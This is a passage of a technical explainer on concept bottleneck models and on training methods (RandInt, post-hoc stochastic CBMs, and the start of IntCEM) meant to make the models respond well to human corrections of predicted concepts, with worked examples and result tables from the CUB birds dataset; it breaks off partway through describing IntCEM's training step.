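# Training concept bottleneck models to make use of human corrections

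## Concept bottleneck models and the correction of their concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts a label in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, it first predicts attributes that a person can read and check, such as black wings, a hooked beak and medium size. It then predicts the species from those attributes alone. The attributes are called concepts, and every training example must be labelled with its concept values as well as its species. Early versions for recognising faces and animals date from 2009, before the design had its current name, but ordinary networks, which go straight from pixels to label, soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resized one layer of a modern network to the number of concepts, added a loss that ties each unit in that layer to one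 concept, and got label accuracy close to that of the ordinary network.

Concept bottleneck models are appealing because a person can correct their list of concepts. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur on an x-ray is only an artefact can change that entry, and the model recomputes its diagnosis. This helps only if the step that turns concepts into a diagnosis responds sensibly to the correction, which depends heavily on how the model learned. Since 2022, researchers have tried to build such corrections into training.

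### What the label predictor receives during training

In this section, x is the input, y is the label and c is the list of true concept values, each 0 or 1. The first part of the model, the concept encoder g, turns x into a list of predicted values p = g(x), where pᵢ is the estimated probability that concept i is present. The second part, the label predictor f, turns a list of concept values into a probability for each possible label. The model's full prediction is f(g(x)). The concepts form a bottleneck because f receives information about the photograph only through them.

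Given a photograph of a raven, the encoder might output 0.97 for black plumage, 0.95 for a black beak and 0.2 for large size, and the label predictor would then predict "crow". *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses these two birds to illustrate how changing only the size from medium to large may change the prediction from crow to raven.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the two parts. The difference that matters most for corrections is the input f receives during training.

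In independent training, f learns from the true values c and the encoder learns separately, so f works from predicted values only once the model is in use. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, its weights are frozen, and f then learns from the predictions p. In joint training, f also receives p, but both parts learn at once, on the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. Errors in predicting the label can then change the concepts themselves. With a small λ, the label loss dominates, and as λ goes to zero the model becomes an ordinary network with no particular tie to the concepts.

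For classification, Koh and colleagues gave the label predictor f logits rather than probabilities in the sequential and joint versions. A logit is the raw score that the sigmoid function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. Because f is fitted to inputs such as −4 or 7, a person cannot correct a concept simply by setting its input to 1.

### The CUB birds

Most of the experiments on corrections use one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes. The labels are noisy because each came from a single crowdworker who was not a birder, and one worker might choose "red belly" where another chose "rufous belly" for the same species. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings,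 all crows get black wings. They then kept the attributes that occur in at least ten species. This left 112 concepts, and later work has mostly used the same 112.

The cleaning also gives every photograph of a species the same concept values, whatever the individual bird looks like and whether or not its beak is in the picture. A "true" wing colour in CUB is therefore the typical wing colour of the species. Supplying it as a correction gives information about the species the model has to predict, so the gains from corrections on CUB are somewhat inflated. Koh and colleagues call their own CUB results optimistic because they assume that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share their concept values.

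### Overwriting a concept

A correction (the literature usually calls it an intervention) overwrites a predicted concept with a value that a person supplies. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, write it with a mask μ, a list with one entry per concept: μᵢ = 1 if the person corrects concept i, and μᵢ = 0 if not. The label predictor then receives, for each concept,

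μᵢ · cᵢ + (1 − μᵢ) · pᵢ

which is the true value where the mask is 1 and the prediction where it is 0. For the raven above, a mask that picks out only the size turns the input (0.97, 0.95, 0.2) into (0.97, 0.95, 1). The encoder does not run again and no weights change. Only f recomputes its answer.

In nearly all experiments, a program rather than a person makes the corrections, replacing the model's predicted concept value with the one in the dataset. For models that work with logits, Koh and colleagues replaced a concept's logit with the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training data if the concept was present, and with the 5th percentile if it was absent. They call this rule ad hoc.

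Most corrections do not fix an error. The sequential and independent models of Koh and colleagues got 3.4% of the concepts on CUB wrong, which is about four out of 112 for an average photograph. If a person corrects all 112 concepts, about 108 of the changes only push a value that was already on the right side further, for instance from 0.9 to 1. These changes still alter the input to f, and together they can move it far from any input that f was trained on.

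Correcting a concept also doesn't imply that the concept causes the outcome. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee, which is a strong sign of arthritis but doesn't cause it. Entering the true value for swelling into the model can still improve the diagnosis, because f uses the concept as evidence.

### Reading an intervention curve

Researchers summarise the effect of corrections in an intervention curve. The horizontal axis counts the concepts corrected so far, and the vertical axis gives label accuracy over the test set. The left end is the model on its own, and the right end is the model with every concept set to its true value. A rising curve means that corrections help on average, a flat one that f largely ignores them, a falling one that true information makes the answers worse. (Where the vertical axis shows error instead of accuracy, as in Koh and colleagues' plots,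 up and down change places.)

A model's initial accuracy is separate from how much corrections improve it. A model that starts at 60% can overtake, after ten corrections, one that starts at 80% but gains little, so which is better depends on how many questions a person will answer in practice. Some papers summarize the curve of accuracy against number of corrections by the area under it, which combines the starting accuracy with the gain.

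The order of the corrections also affects the curve. Koh and colleagues used a fixed order on their x-ray data, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most on held-out data. On CUB they chose concepts at random, and they note that many of the concepts they asked about were probably irrelevant to the bird in the image.

On CUB, the horizontal axis usually counts groups of concepts. Many of the 112 concepts are mutually exclusive; for example, a wing can't be both mainly red and mainly black. A person is unlikely to answer a separate yes-or-no question for every colour, so the experimenters assume a single question about wing colour and set all the wing-colour concepts together. This gives 28 groups with an average of four concepts each, so "seven corrections" on such a curve can mean about 28 overwritten values.

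### When the concepts do not suffice

A concept set is incomplete when it lacks information that the label requires. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines completeness using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The set is complete if I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the photograph X adds almost no information about the species Y once all the concepts C are known. He argues that real datasets rarely meet this condition, because annotation costs money and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need.

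Researchers study the problem by withholding concepts from the model. A common variant of CUB keeps a quarter of the concept groups, which leaves 22 concepts in 7 groups. Another test uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Eight yes-or-no attributes of a face define 256 classes, but the model gets only six of the attributes as concepts, so four classes remain possible even after a person corrects all six.

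Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues trained the standard designs on both versions of CUB. The table gives each design's label accuracy before any correction. The last row is the concept embedding model, which has a wider bottleneck and is discussed below.

| Model | What f receives in training | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | True values | 60.3% | 44.8% |
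| Sequential CBM | Predictions of a frozen encoder | 53.4% | 40.0% |
| Joint CBM, probabilities | Predictions of an encoder still learning | 75.0% | 59.7% |
| Joint CBM, logits | The same, as raw scores | 78.2% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | Vectors mixed by the predictions | 79.0% | 75.5% |

With the smaller concept set, the independent model loses about 15 points and the concept embedding model loses fewer than 4. The absolute figures are not comparable between papers. Koh and colleagues used a different encoder network and different training settings, and reported about 76% for independent and sequential training on the full set and 80% for joint training.

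Leakage probably explains much of why a jointly trained model with 22 concepts stays so far ahead of an independent one with the same 22. Leakage occurs when the predicted values carry information beyond the concepts they stand for. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images and trained an encoder on just two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so their true values give no information about whether a digit is odd or even. Yet a label predictor working from the two predicted probabilities got odd or even right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities vary with an image's distance from the encoder's decision boundary, and that distance reflects the shape of the digit.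 The encoder was trained without the odd-or-even task, so leakage can occur without joint training.

A second experiment in the same paper is relevant to corrections. Three independent yes-or-no facts determine the label, which is positive when at least two of them are true, but the model gets only two of the facts as concepts. A label predictor that uses the true values of these two reaches an AUC of 0.875 (the AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one). A jointly trained model with the same two concepts reached 0.999 because it had encoded the third fact in the decimals of the other two. If a person corrected both concepts to their true values, the model would get worse, because f would receive zeros or ones in place of the decimals, and no label predictor can achieve an AUC above 0.875 from those.

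Arguments of this kind underlie the common view that leakage weakens the response to corrections, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states as a general claim. Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that it holds in general. On the 22-concept version of CUB, he finds several leaky models that respond to corrections at least as well as a nearly leak-free independent CBM, and others whose curves are flat. Leakage therefore cannot be the whole explanation. In his account, the response depends on whether a correction wipes out the values that hold the extra information, and on how f learned to use those values.

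Some designs carry the extra information in a residual pathway, a set of additional variables without concept labels that are computed from the input and passed to f alongside the concepts. The simplest case is the hybrid CBM, which adds a block of free units to the bottleneck. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a free unit does not keep extra information out of the labelled units, since in their three-fact task it did not reliably learn the missing fact. Koh and colleagues had already warned that the residual pathway may also carry information about the concept a person is correcting, which the correction does not change. The 2022 experiments of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues support this warning. Their hybrid models on CUB, with 112 concept units and 1,680 free units, predicted well without correction, but their accuracy hardly changed when concepts were corrected.

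### Two vectors per concept

The concept embedding model (CEM), which the same 2022 paper introduced, widens the bottleneck in another way. For each concept the encoder computes two vectors, vᵢ⁺ for "present" and vᵢ⁻ for "absent", with 16 numbers each in the image experiments. Both depend on the photograph, so the "black wings, present" vector of one bird differs from that of another. A small scoring function, shared by all the concepts, takes the two vectors and returns the probability pᵢ. The label predictor then receives the mixture

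pᵢ · vᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) · vᵢ⁻

for every concept, laid end to end. On CUB that makes 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

To correct a concept, a person sets its mixing weight to 1 or 0. If the model predicts a concept with probability 0.1 and the person knows that the concept is present, the correction replaces the mixture 0.1 · vᵢ⁺ + 0.9 · vᵢ⁻ with vᵢ⁺ alone. In the same mask notation as before, the mixing weight is μᵢ · cᵢ + (1 − μᵢ) · pᵢ. An ordinary CBM is the special case in which vᵢ⁺ is the number 1 and vᵢ⁻ the number 0.

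Correcting a concept in an ordinary CBM replaces its value and removes any other information the old value carried. In a CEM, the replacement is again a vector computed from the photograph, so it can contain leaked information of its own. CEMs also leaked more in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark study that measured how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. The CEM scored 0.098 and the CBM 0.052, though each was trained only once. The probabilities pᵢ alone therefore give an incomplete account of what f used.

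The architecture alone does not make a model respond well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained their concept embedding models with RandInt, which replaces random concepts with their true values during training. Models trained without it responded clearly less to corrections.

### How the training regime changes the effect of a correction

The evidence that training matters goes back to Koh and colleagues. Besides CUB, they used knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, with ten graded concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a label that grades the severity of the disease from 0 to 3. Two corrections reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

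The curves for the three regimes crossed, however. With no corrections, the sequential and joint models had a slightly lower error than the independent model, 0.418 against 0.435. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model had the lowest error. Koh and colleagues explain this by the values f was trained on, which were true concept values in the independent model and predicted ones in the sequential and joint models. Full correction therefore gives f the kind of input it was trained on only in the independent model.

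They also trained a joint model with a much smaller λ, which gave far more weight to predicting the label than to predicting the concepts. Its bottleneck matched the true concepts less well, and replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly raised its error.

On CUB, corrections again helped the independent model most, and they did not improve the standard joint model, whose f took logits as input. Koh and colleagues suspected that their percentile rule was the cause, so they trained another joint model whose f took probabilities, so that a correction could set a concept to 0 or 1. Corrections then worked better, but error without them rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, which matters to anyone who expects few corrections.

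One of their results does not fit the explanation based on inputs. When they replaced the three-layer label predictor on the x-rays with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, even in the independent model, although accuracy before correction was similar. They could not explain this. The form of f evidently matters too, and a better match between training and use may not solve the whole problem.

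The mismatch is wider than the comparison of regimes suggests, because the three regimes train f on only two of the possible masks. Sequential and joint training fit f only where every μᵢ is 0, and independent training only where every μᵢ is 1. With 28 groups, there are 2²⁸ possible masks, about 268 million. A person who answers five questions about a bird leaves f with five groups of true values and 23 groups of predictions, a combination that none of the regimes trains it on.

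A truthful correction can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the encoder outputs p = 0.6 when a bird's beak is hooked and p = 0.4 when it is not. Because this difference is small, f learns large weights. The concept adds 20 × (p − 0.5) points to species A and 10 × (p − 0.5) to species B, both of which have hooked beaks. The bird is a B, and its other concepts favour B by 3 points. At p = 0.6, the beak adds 2 points to A and 1 to B, so B wins by 2. When a person correctly confirms that the beak is hooked, p becomes 1. The beak then adds 10 points to A and 5 to B, so A wins by 2. Ordinary training does not penalise this error, because p never equals 1 during training.

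Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues argue that corrections have had uneven results because CBMs are trained without them and the loss does not reward responding well to them. The remedies proposed since 2022 put true concept values into f's input during training. RandInt inserts them at random, and the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM) inserts them in whole sequences.

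## Replacing random concepts with their true values during training

The most direct way to prepare a model for corrections is to correct its concept predictions during training. Every training example comes with its true concept values, so a program can supply the corrections. RandInt, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used for their concept embedding models, corrects each concept with the same fixed probability, whether or not the prediction was wrong.

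### The algorithm and its loss

Let r be the replacement probability (p_int in the papers). For a training photograph with k concepts, one step of RandInt runs as follows.

1. The encoder computes the predicted probabilities p₁ to pₖ.
2. For each concept separately, the program draws μᵢ, which is 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise.
3. The value for concept i (in a CEM, its mixing weight) becomes μᵢ · cᵢ + (1 − μᵢ) · pᵢ, as when a person corrects it.
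4. The label predictor f computes a label from these inputs, and the label loss scores the result. The concept loss still scores the encoder's own pᵢ, so a replacement does not hide the encoder's mistakes.
5. Gradient descent updates the weights, and the next step starts with new draws.

Random replacement happens only during training. Afterwards, the model uses its own predictions except where a person overwrites them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report no significant increase in training time, because the replacement amounts to multiplying the list of probabilities by a random list of zeros and ones.

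Averaged over the draws, the method minimises

L(r) = E[ Σ_μ r^|μ| · (1 − r)^(k − |μ|) · ℓ(y, f(μ · c + (1 − μ) · p)) ] + λ · concept loss

where ℓ is the label loss, |μ| is the number of replaced concepts, E is the average over the training examples, and the sum runs over all 2ᵏ masks. No computer could evaluate that sum for the 112 concepts of CUB, which allow about 5 × 10³³ masks. Each training step samples a mask instead, and the gradient it gives is correct on average.

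The label part of L(r) is also the average label loss the model would have in use if a person corrected each concept independently with probability r. Choosing r therefore means guessing how much help the model will get. Ordinary training corresponds to no help. Setting r to 0.25 means expecting a person to supply, on average, a quarter of the concept values for each photograph, or 28 on CUB.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare RandInt to dropout, a common technique that switches off random units of a network during training. Training with either one resembles fitting a very large family of models that share their weights. But RandInt replaces predicted concepts with their true values, whereas dropout removes information from the next layer's input.

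### Which vectors the label gradient reaches

In a concept embedding model, a replacement changes what the concept vectors learn as well as what f learns. Take the raven from the previous section, a large bird for which the encoder puts the probability of "large" at only 0.2. Without a replacement, the label predictor receives the mixture 0.2 · v⁺ + 0.8 · v⁻. If G is the gradient of the label loss with respect to that mixture, then by the chain rule v⁺ receives 0.2 · G and v⁻ receives 0.8 · G. The training step therefore mostly adjusts the "not large" vector to help predict "raven", even though the bird is large. The probability also receives a gradient, G · (v⁺ − v⁻), so the label loss can change the estimate of the bird's size to improve the species prediction.

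If RandInt replaces the concept, the mixing weight is 1, so v⁺ receives all of G and v⁻ receives none. The probability no longer enters the mixture, so the label loss cannot change it through this concept. The concept loss still trains both vectors, because the scoring function computes the probability from both.

This matters for corrections because when a person confirms that a bird is large, the model uses v⁺ at full weight. Without RandInt, the label loss has trained v⁺ only weakly on birds whose size the encoder gets wrong, which are the birds that most need the correction. Each replacement helps less as the encoder improves. At a predicted probability of 0.97, v⁺ already receives 97% of the gradient, so the replacement hardly changes the training step. Networks usually fit their training photographs better than new ones, so RandInt probably replaces fewer serious concept errors during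 training than the model will make in use.

An ordinary CBM has no vectors to train in this way. Replacing a concept's prediction with its true value only stops the label loss gradient from reaching that prediction in that step. On average, the gradient reaches each prediction in a fraction 1 − r of the steps, which pushes the encoder in the same direction as a larger λ.

### How much replacement helps

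To choose r, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained concept embedding models on CUB with a range of values. They measured accuracy on validation photographs without corrections, then with a growing number of concept groups corrected. Models trained with a higher r gained more from corrections, but the improvement levelled off at around 0.25. Accuracy without corrections fell slightly as r rose. The researchers used 0.25 for all their datasets and found that it also worked well on the others.

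The ablation uses only CUB, which is a favourable dataset for RandInt. Its cleaned concept labels are the same for every bird of a species, so each true value that RandInt inserts is reliable evidence of the species. With noisier concept labels, the size of the gain and the value of r at which it levels off could both differ.

RandInt also helped the concept embedding models on CelebA, where the concept set is incomplete. Once a large part of the bottleneck held true values, the models trained with RandInt overtook the ordinary CBMs.

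RandInt helped other designs much less. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained ordinary CBMs with r = 0.25, the response to corrections improved slightly on CUB and got worse on CelebA. They attribute the decline on CelebA to its incomplete concept set. When the concepts do not determine the label, RandInt acts like dropout on an ordinary CBM, and f learns to depend less on any single concept, including the correct values a person might later supply. A CEM avoids this because the label loss can still adjust the vector that a replacement leaves in place. Hybrid CBMs trained with RandInt also performed much worse than CEMs once corrections began.

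Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested RandInt on MixCEM, a successor of the CEM, by training it with r = 0 and r = 0.25 on all their tasks. On test images like those in training, RandInt generally helped, but the improvement was much smaller than the one reported for CEMs in 2022. They attribute this to an extra term in MixCEM's loss, which already penalises label errors when every concept is set to its true value.

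If that account is right, RandInt helps a CEM more by training it on true values of any kind than by training it on particular mixtures of true and predicted values. The evidence is indirect, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared MixCEM's gain with the gain plotted in the earlier paper rather than retraining CEMs alongside it. MixCEM also has other features that could make it respond well to corrections, such as a part of each concept's vector that does not depend on the photograph.

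### Between sequential and independent training

For the label predictor of an ordinary CBM, two of the older training regimes are special cases of RandInt. At r = 0, no concepts are replaced, so the label loss is ℓ(y, f(p)). With a frozen encoder, this is sequential training. At r = 1, every concept is replaced, so the label loss is ℓ(y, f(c)). This loss doesn't depend on the predictions p, so it cannot affect the encoder, and the encoder and label predictor learn separately even if they are trained at the same time. This is independent training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also note that RandInt approaches independent training as r approaches 1, and they expect some benefit from this when the concept set is complete.

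Even at r = 1, a CEM differs from an independently trained model. Its label predictor still receives vectors computed from the photograph, and the label loss still trains the vector that matches each true value. Only the predicted probabilities are unaffected by the label loss.

The same paper compared independent CBMs with a CEM trained at r = 0.25. On CUB the independent models tended to respond better to correct values. On CelebA they improved only mildly, and the CEM outperformed them by a large margin. The bottlenecks also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement probability, but the results fit the idea that training f only on true values works best where those values determine the label.

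Between the two ends, RandInt trains f on mixtures of true and predicted concept values, which neither regime supplies. The input doesn't mark which values were corrected, so the best f can do for a given input is output the label frequencies among all the training cases that produce it, whichever mask was used.

### Two concepts whose errors go together

Suppose a label always equals concept 1, which is present in half of all cases, and concept 2 is always absent. In 80% of cases the detector reports both concepts correctly. In the other 20% it reports the opposite of concept 1 and reports concept 2 as present. The detector is fixed and outputs only zeros and ones, and f can learn any rule for the four possible inputs.

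Without replacement, f can reach 100% accuracy by copying the reported value of concept 1 when concept 2 is reported absent and flipping it when concept 2 is reported present. Flipping works because the detector's reports that concept 2 is present are false and occur only when it also has concept 1 wrong.

When the detector has erred, correcting only one concept turns a right answer into a wrong one, even though the correction is truthful. If a person corrects concept 1, concept 2 is still "present", so f flips a value that is now right. If the person corrects concept 2 instead, it becomes "absent", so f copies the wrong value of concept 1. Correcting both restores the right answer. The intervention curve therefore falls from 100% to 80% after one correction and returns to 100% after two.

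With replacement probability r, the cases in which the detector errs reach f in four forms. With probability (1 − r)² nothing changes. With probability r(1 − r) only concept 1 is true to life, with the same probability only concept 2 is, and with probability r² both are. Consider the inputs in which concept 2 reads "present". They arise only from detector errors in which RandInt has left concept 2 alone. Among them, concept 1 is still flipped in a share

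(1 − r)² / [(1 − r)² + r(1 − r)] = 1 − r

of cases. The best f therefore gives probability 1 − r to the flipped label and r to the label that concept 1 states. When concept 2 reads "absent", f gives the stated label the probability (0.8 + 0.2r²) / (0.8 + 0.2r). The second number is below 1 because RandInt sometimes corrects concept 2 and leaves the wrong value of concept 1 in place.

At r = 0.25 these probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.956. If nobody corrects anything, f still picks the right label every time, because both exceed one half. It is less sure of itself, however. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right label, rises from 0 to

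0.8 × (−ln 0.956) + 0.2 × (−ln 0.75) ≈ 0.09 nat,

the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A plot of accuracy would not register this cost at all.

The table gives accuracy and average NLL for three values of r.

| Concepts corrected | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0.09 | 80%, 0.23 |
| Concept 1 | 80%, infinite | 80%, 0.31 | 100%, 0.15 |
| Concept 2 | 80%, infinite | 80%, 0.66 | 80%, 0.63 |
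| Both | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0.05 | 100%, 0.05 |

At r = 0.25, correcting one concept still turns right answers into wrong ones, although RandInt makes f less certain of the wrong answers. After a correction of concept 1, f gives the right label a probability of 25%, up from zero. The answer changes only when r exceeds one half, and then f stops flipping and mislabels the inputs whose concept errors nobody has corrected. No r achieves 100% in both of the top rows, because the same input, with concept 2 reported present, requires one label if a person has corrected concept 1 and the other if nobody has.

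A label predictor that also received the mask μ could distinguish these two situations and predict the correct label in both. Correcting concept 2 alone would still leave it at 80%, because that correction removes the only sign that the detector made a mistake.

Unlike those in the example, real models' predictions are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so a model could in principle recognise a correction by its exact value, although 1 is hard to distinguish from a confident prediction of 0.999. In the 2022 experiments, f was also a single linear layer, which cannot learn to flip one input depending on another. A CEM might still achieve something similar by encoding signs of a doubtful photograph in its vectors. The ablation on CUB does not settle whether trained models often rely on paired errors of this sort. Still, the example shows that corrections can do damage even when the average over masks,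 which RandInt minimises, is low.

### How many concepts RandInt replaces at once

RandInt replaces each concept independently with a fixed probability r, so the number of replacements varies. With 112 concepts and r = 0.25, it replaces 28 on average, with a standard deviation of √(112 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.6. It replaces between 19 and 37 concepts about 96% of the time.

When a person answers one or two questions about a bird, the number of true values is far outside this range. Two questions on CUB set about eight concept values, and only about one draw in a million replaces eight or fewer. The models in the 2022 paper trained on at most about 6,000 photographs for at most 300 passes, or 1.8 million draws, so a draw with so few true values would come up about twice in the whole run. The chance that a draw replaces nothing is 0.75¹¹², about 1 in 10¹⁴, so f practically never trains on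 predicted values alone, which are its input when nobody corrects the model.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues define the draw as independent for each concept, and use the 28 groups of related concepts only when they describe corrections at test time. In a group of four concepts, independent draws leave all four alone 32% of the time and replace all four only 0.4% of the time. In the remaining 68%, f receives a mix of true values and predictions, such as the true value for black wings next to a predicted probability for brown wings. The usual test never produces such a mix within a group, because it corrects whole groups. If the program drew once per group, it would replace 7 groups on average with a standard deviation of 2.3, and 1.7% of draws would replace two groups or fewer. Such draws would still be uncommon, but they would account for about 30,000 presentations instead of two.

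Despite this gap, accuracy without corrections fell only slightly in the ablation, probably because the label predictor is linear. It computes each species' score as a sum with one contribution per concept, so the amount that a correction adds to a score does not depend on how many other concepts have true values. What f learns from a photograph with 28 replacements therefore carries over, at least in part, to a photograph with one. The probabilities are less certain to carry over, because training on inputs where a quarter of the concepts always have their true values can leave f with weights that are too large or too small for inputs without corrections. If the label predictor had hidden layers, a correction's effect on the scores could also depend on the values of the other concepts.

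The problem largely disappears when there are few concepts. With the six concepts of CelebA, a draw at r = 0.25 replaces none of them 18% of the time and exactly one 36% of the time. Replacing all six is rare, happening in about 1 draw in 4,100.

Drawing a new r uniformly between 0 and 1 for each example would make every number of replacements from 0 to 112 equally likely. The published RandInt uses a single fixed value of r instead.

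### Replacing a fixed number and averaging several draws

Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead fixed the number of replacements. Their model, the PSCBM, is an ordinary trained CBM with its weights frozen and a covariance matrix Σ added. The concept logits then follow a multivariate normal distribution. Its mean m is the list of logits that the original CBM predicts, and Σ sets their spread and correlations. To make a prediction, the program samples several sets of logits, turns each into a list of zeros and ones, runs f on every list and averages the results.

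The covariance lets one correction revise other concepts. If S is the set of corrected concepts, η_S their new logits and R the remaining concepts, the mean of the remaining logits moves to

m_R + Σ_RS · Σ_SS⁻¹ · (η_S − m_S).

Suppose the old model gives "black wings" a logit of −1 (a probability of 27%) and "black beak" a logit of −0.5 (38%). Both logits have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. A person confirms that the wings are black, and the program raises that logit to 3. The logit for the beak then rises by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to 1.9, a probability of 87%. In an ordinary CBM, the beak's probability would have stayed at 38%.

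The loss for learning Σ has three parts. With M sampled lists of logits η⁽¹⁾ to η⁽ᴹ⁾, σ for the sigmoid function and c⁽ᵐ⁾ for the zeros and ones drawn from σ(η⁽ᵐ⁾), it is

L = −log Σ_m exp( −Σᵢ BCE(cᵢ, σ(ηᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾)) ) + λ₁ · CE(y, (1/M) Σ_m f(c⁽ᵐ⁾)) + λ₂ · Σ_{i≠j} (Σ⁻¹)ᵢⱼ

The first part is the concept loss, which uses binary cross-entropy (BCE) to measure how far a predicted probability is from the true value. This loss is low if at least some of the samples match the true concepts well. The second part is the label loss, a cross-entropy (CE) on the averaged prediction. The third part penalizes the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance to keep the dependencies sparse.

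Hoffmann and colleagues trained one version with this loss alone and another with simulated corrections. For the second, the program picks a random set of exactly 20% of the concepts, about 22 of the 112, and gives them their true values. It updates the remaining concepts by the formula above and computes L. It does this for 20 random sets per photograph in every pass and averages the 20 losses:

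L_corr = (1/20) · [L(S₁) + … + L(S₂₀)]

Averaging over 20 random sets of concepts reduces the noise in the gradient. For a given photograph, the part of the variance that comes from the choice of concepts falls to a twentieth of its value with a single set. Using more than 20 sets brought no further improvement.

The simulated corrections also serve a different purpose here than in RandInt. Because the encoder and f stay frozen, the corrections can only adjust how much correcting one concept changes the others, and cannot train f to handle true values.

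The table gives the results on CUB. The area under the intervention curve lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means perfect accuracy at every number of corrections. In one test, the program first corrected the concept whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5, and in the other it chose at random. The stochastic CBM (SCBM) uses the same kind of covariance but learns the whole model from scratch.

| Model | Area, most uncertain first | Area, random order | Training time |
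|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.9551 | 0.8927 | 7,204 s |
| SCBM | 0.9671 | 0.9085 | 8,134 s |
| PSCBM, no simulated corrections | 0.9680 | 0.9081 | 740 s |
| PSCBM, simulated corrections | 0.9704 | 0.8846 | 14,084 s |

Simulating corrections during training raises the area from 0.9680 to 0.9704 when the most uncertain concept is corrected first. The standard deviations over nine runs are 0.0003 and 0.0002, so the gain is unlikely to be chance, and accuracy without corrections hardly changes. But the gain is small compared with that from the covariance alone, which raised the area by 0.0129 over the ordinary CBM, about five times as much. Training time rises from 12 minutes to almost four hours, a factor of 19, roughly as expected from computing the loss 20 times per photograph. That is nearly twice as long as training the original CBM took, which removes much of the appeal of adding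 a small part to a finished model.

With a random order, the result reverses. The version trained with simulated corrections scores 0.8846, below both the version trained without them and the ordinary CBM. Hoffmann and colleagues write that both versions beat the ordinary CBM when the order is random, but their own figures contradict this for the version trained with corrections. The reversal is surprising because the training sets were random too. The fixed number of replacements may contribute to it. The model learned its covariance from sets of about 22 concepts, never from a set of one or five, so it may spread the effect of a few corrections too far or in the wrong direction. In the test that starts with the most uncertain concepts, this version overtakes the SCBM only after about 20 corrections, close to the number used in training. Neither observation proves the explanation, and nobody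 has reported the same experiment with other set sizes.

Training with simulated corrections also made the model depend on how corrected values were set. During training, the program set a corrected concept's probability to nearly 0 or 1. When the test instead used the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues, again correcting the most uncertain concepts first, the area fell to 0.9036 for the version trained with corrections but stayed at 0.9665 for the one trained without them.

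All of these figures come from CUB, and Hoffmann and colleagues name the use of a single dataset as the main limitation of their study. They suggest varying the number of concepts corrected during training and choosing them by a better method than random selection. Random selection is unrealistic because a person would rather answer the questions that matter most for the bird in front of them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had already designed IntCEM in 2023 around the observation that the effect of corrections depends heavily on their order.

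## Training on sequences of corrections with a heavier penalty after them

IntCEM, the intervention-aware concept embedding model, keeps the two vectors per concept of a CEM but changes how the model learns from corrections. In the 2023 paper that introduced it, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues find two faults in RandInt. First, RandInt penalises a wrong label equally however many concepts have been set to their true values. A model that misnames a bird after 40 corrections gets the same penalty as one that misnames it after 20, so in their view nothing in training pushes the model to do better as it receives more corrections. Second, RandInt treats all concepts as equally likely to be corrected, even though a person has limited time and correcting some concepts helps far more than correcting others.

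Equal penalties are a problem only when f has to accept a higher loss in some cases to lower it in others. If the input showed how many corrections had been made, and f could fit each case separately, it would reach the lowest loss in every case whatever the penalties were. The model f may be too simple to do this, like the single linear layer used on CUB, which applies the same weights whatever the mask. The same input can also call for two different labels, as in the earlier example of two concepts with correlated errors.

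### One training step

For each photograph from CUB, the encoder runs once and produces two vectors and a probability for each of the 112 concepts. To choose a starting mask μ⁽⁰⁾, the program draws once for each of the 28 groups of mutually exclusive concepts, unlike RandInt as the 2022 paper defines it. It selects each group with a probability of 0.25 and gives every concept in a selected group its true value. If it selects seven groups, which is the average, the label predictor computes a label from the true values in those seven and the predictions in the other 21, and the program records the label loss.

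Next, the program draws a length T, say 4, and adds four more corrections one at a time. The intervention policy, a small network trained alongside the rest, picks the group for each correction. Each correction adds one group to the mask and sets the mixing weights of that group's concepts to 0 or 1. After the fourth correction, f computes a second label from 11 corrected groups and 17 predicted ones, and the program records a second label loss. If the policy picks a group that already has its true values, the mask doesn't change, so T is an upper limit on the number of new corrections.

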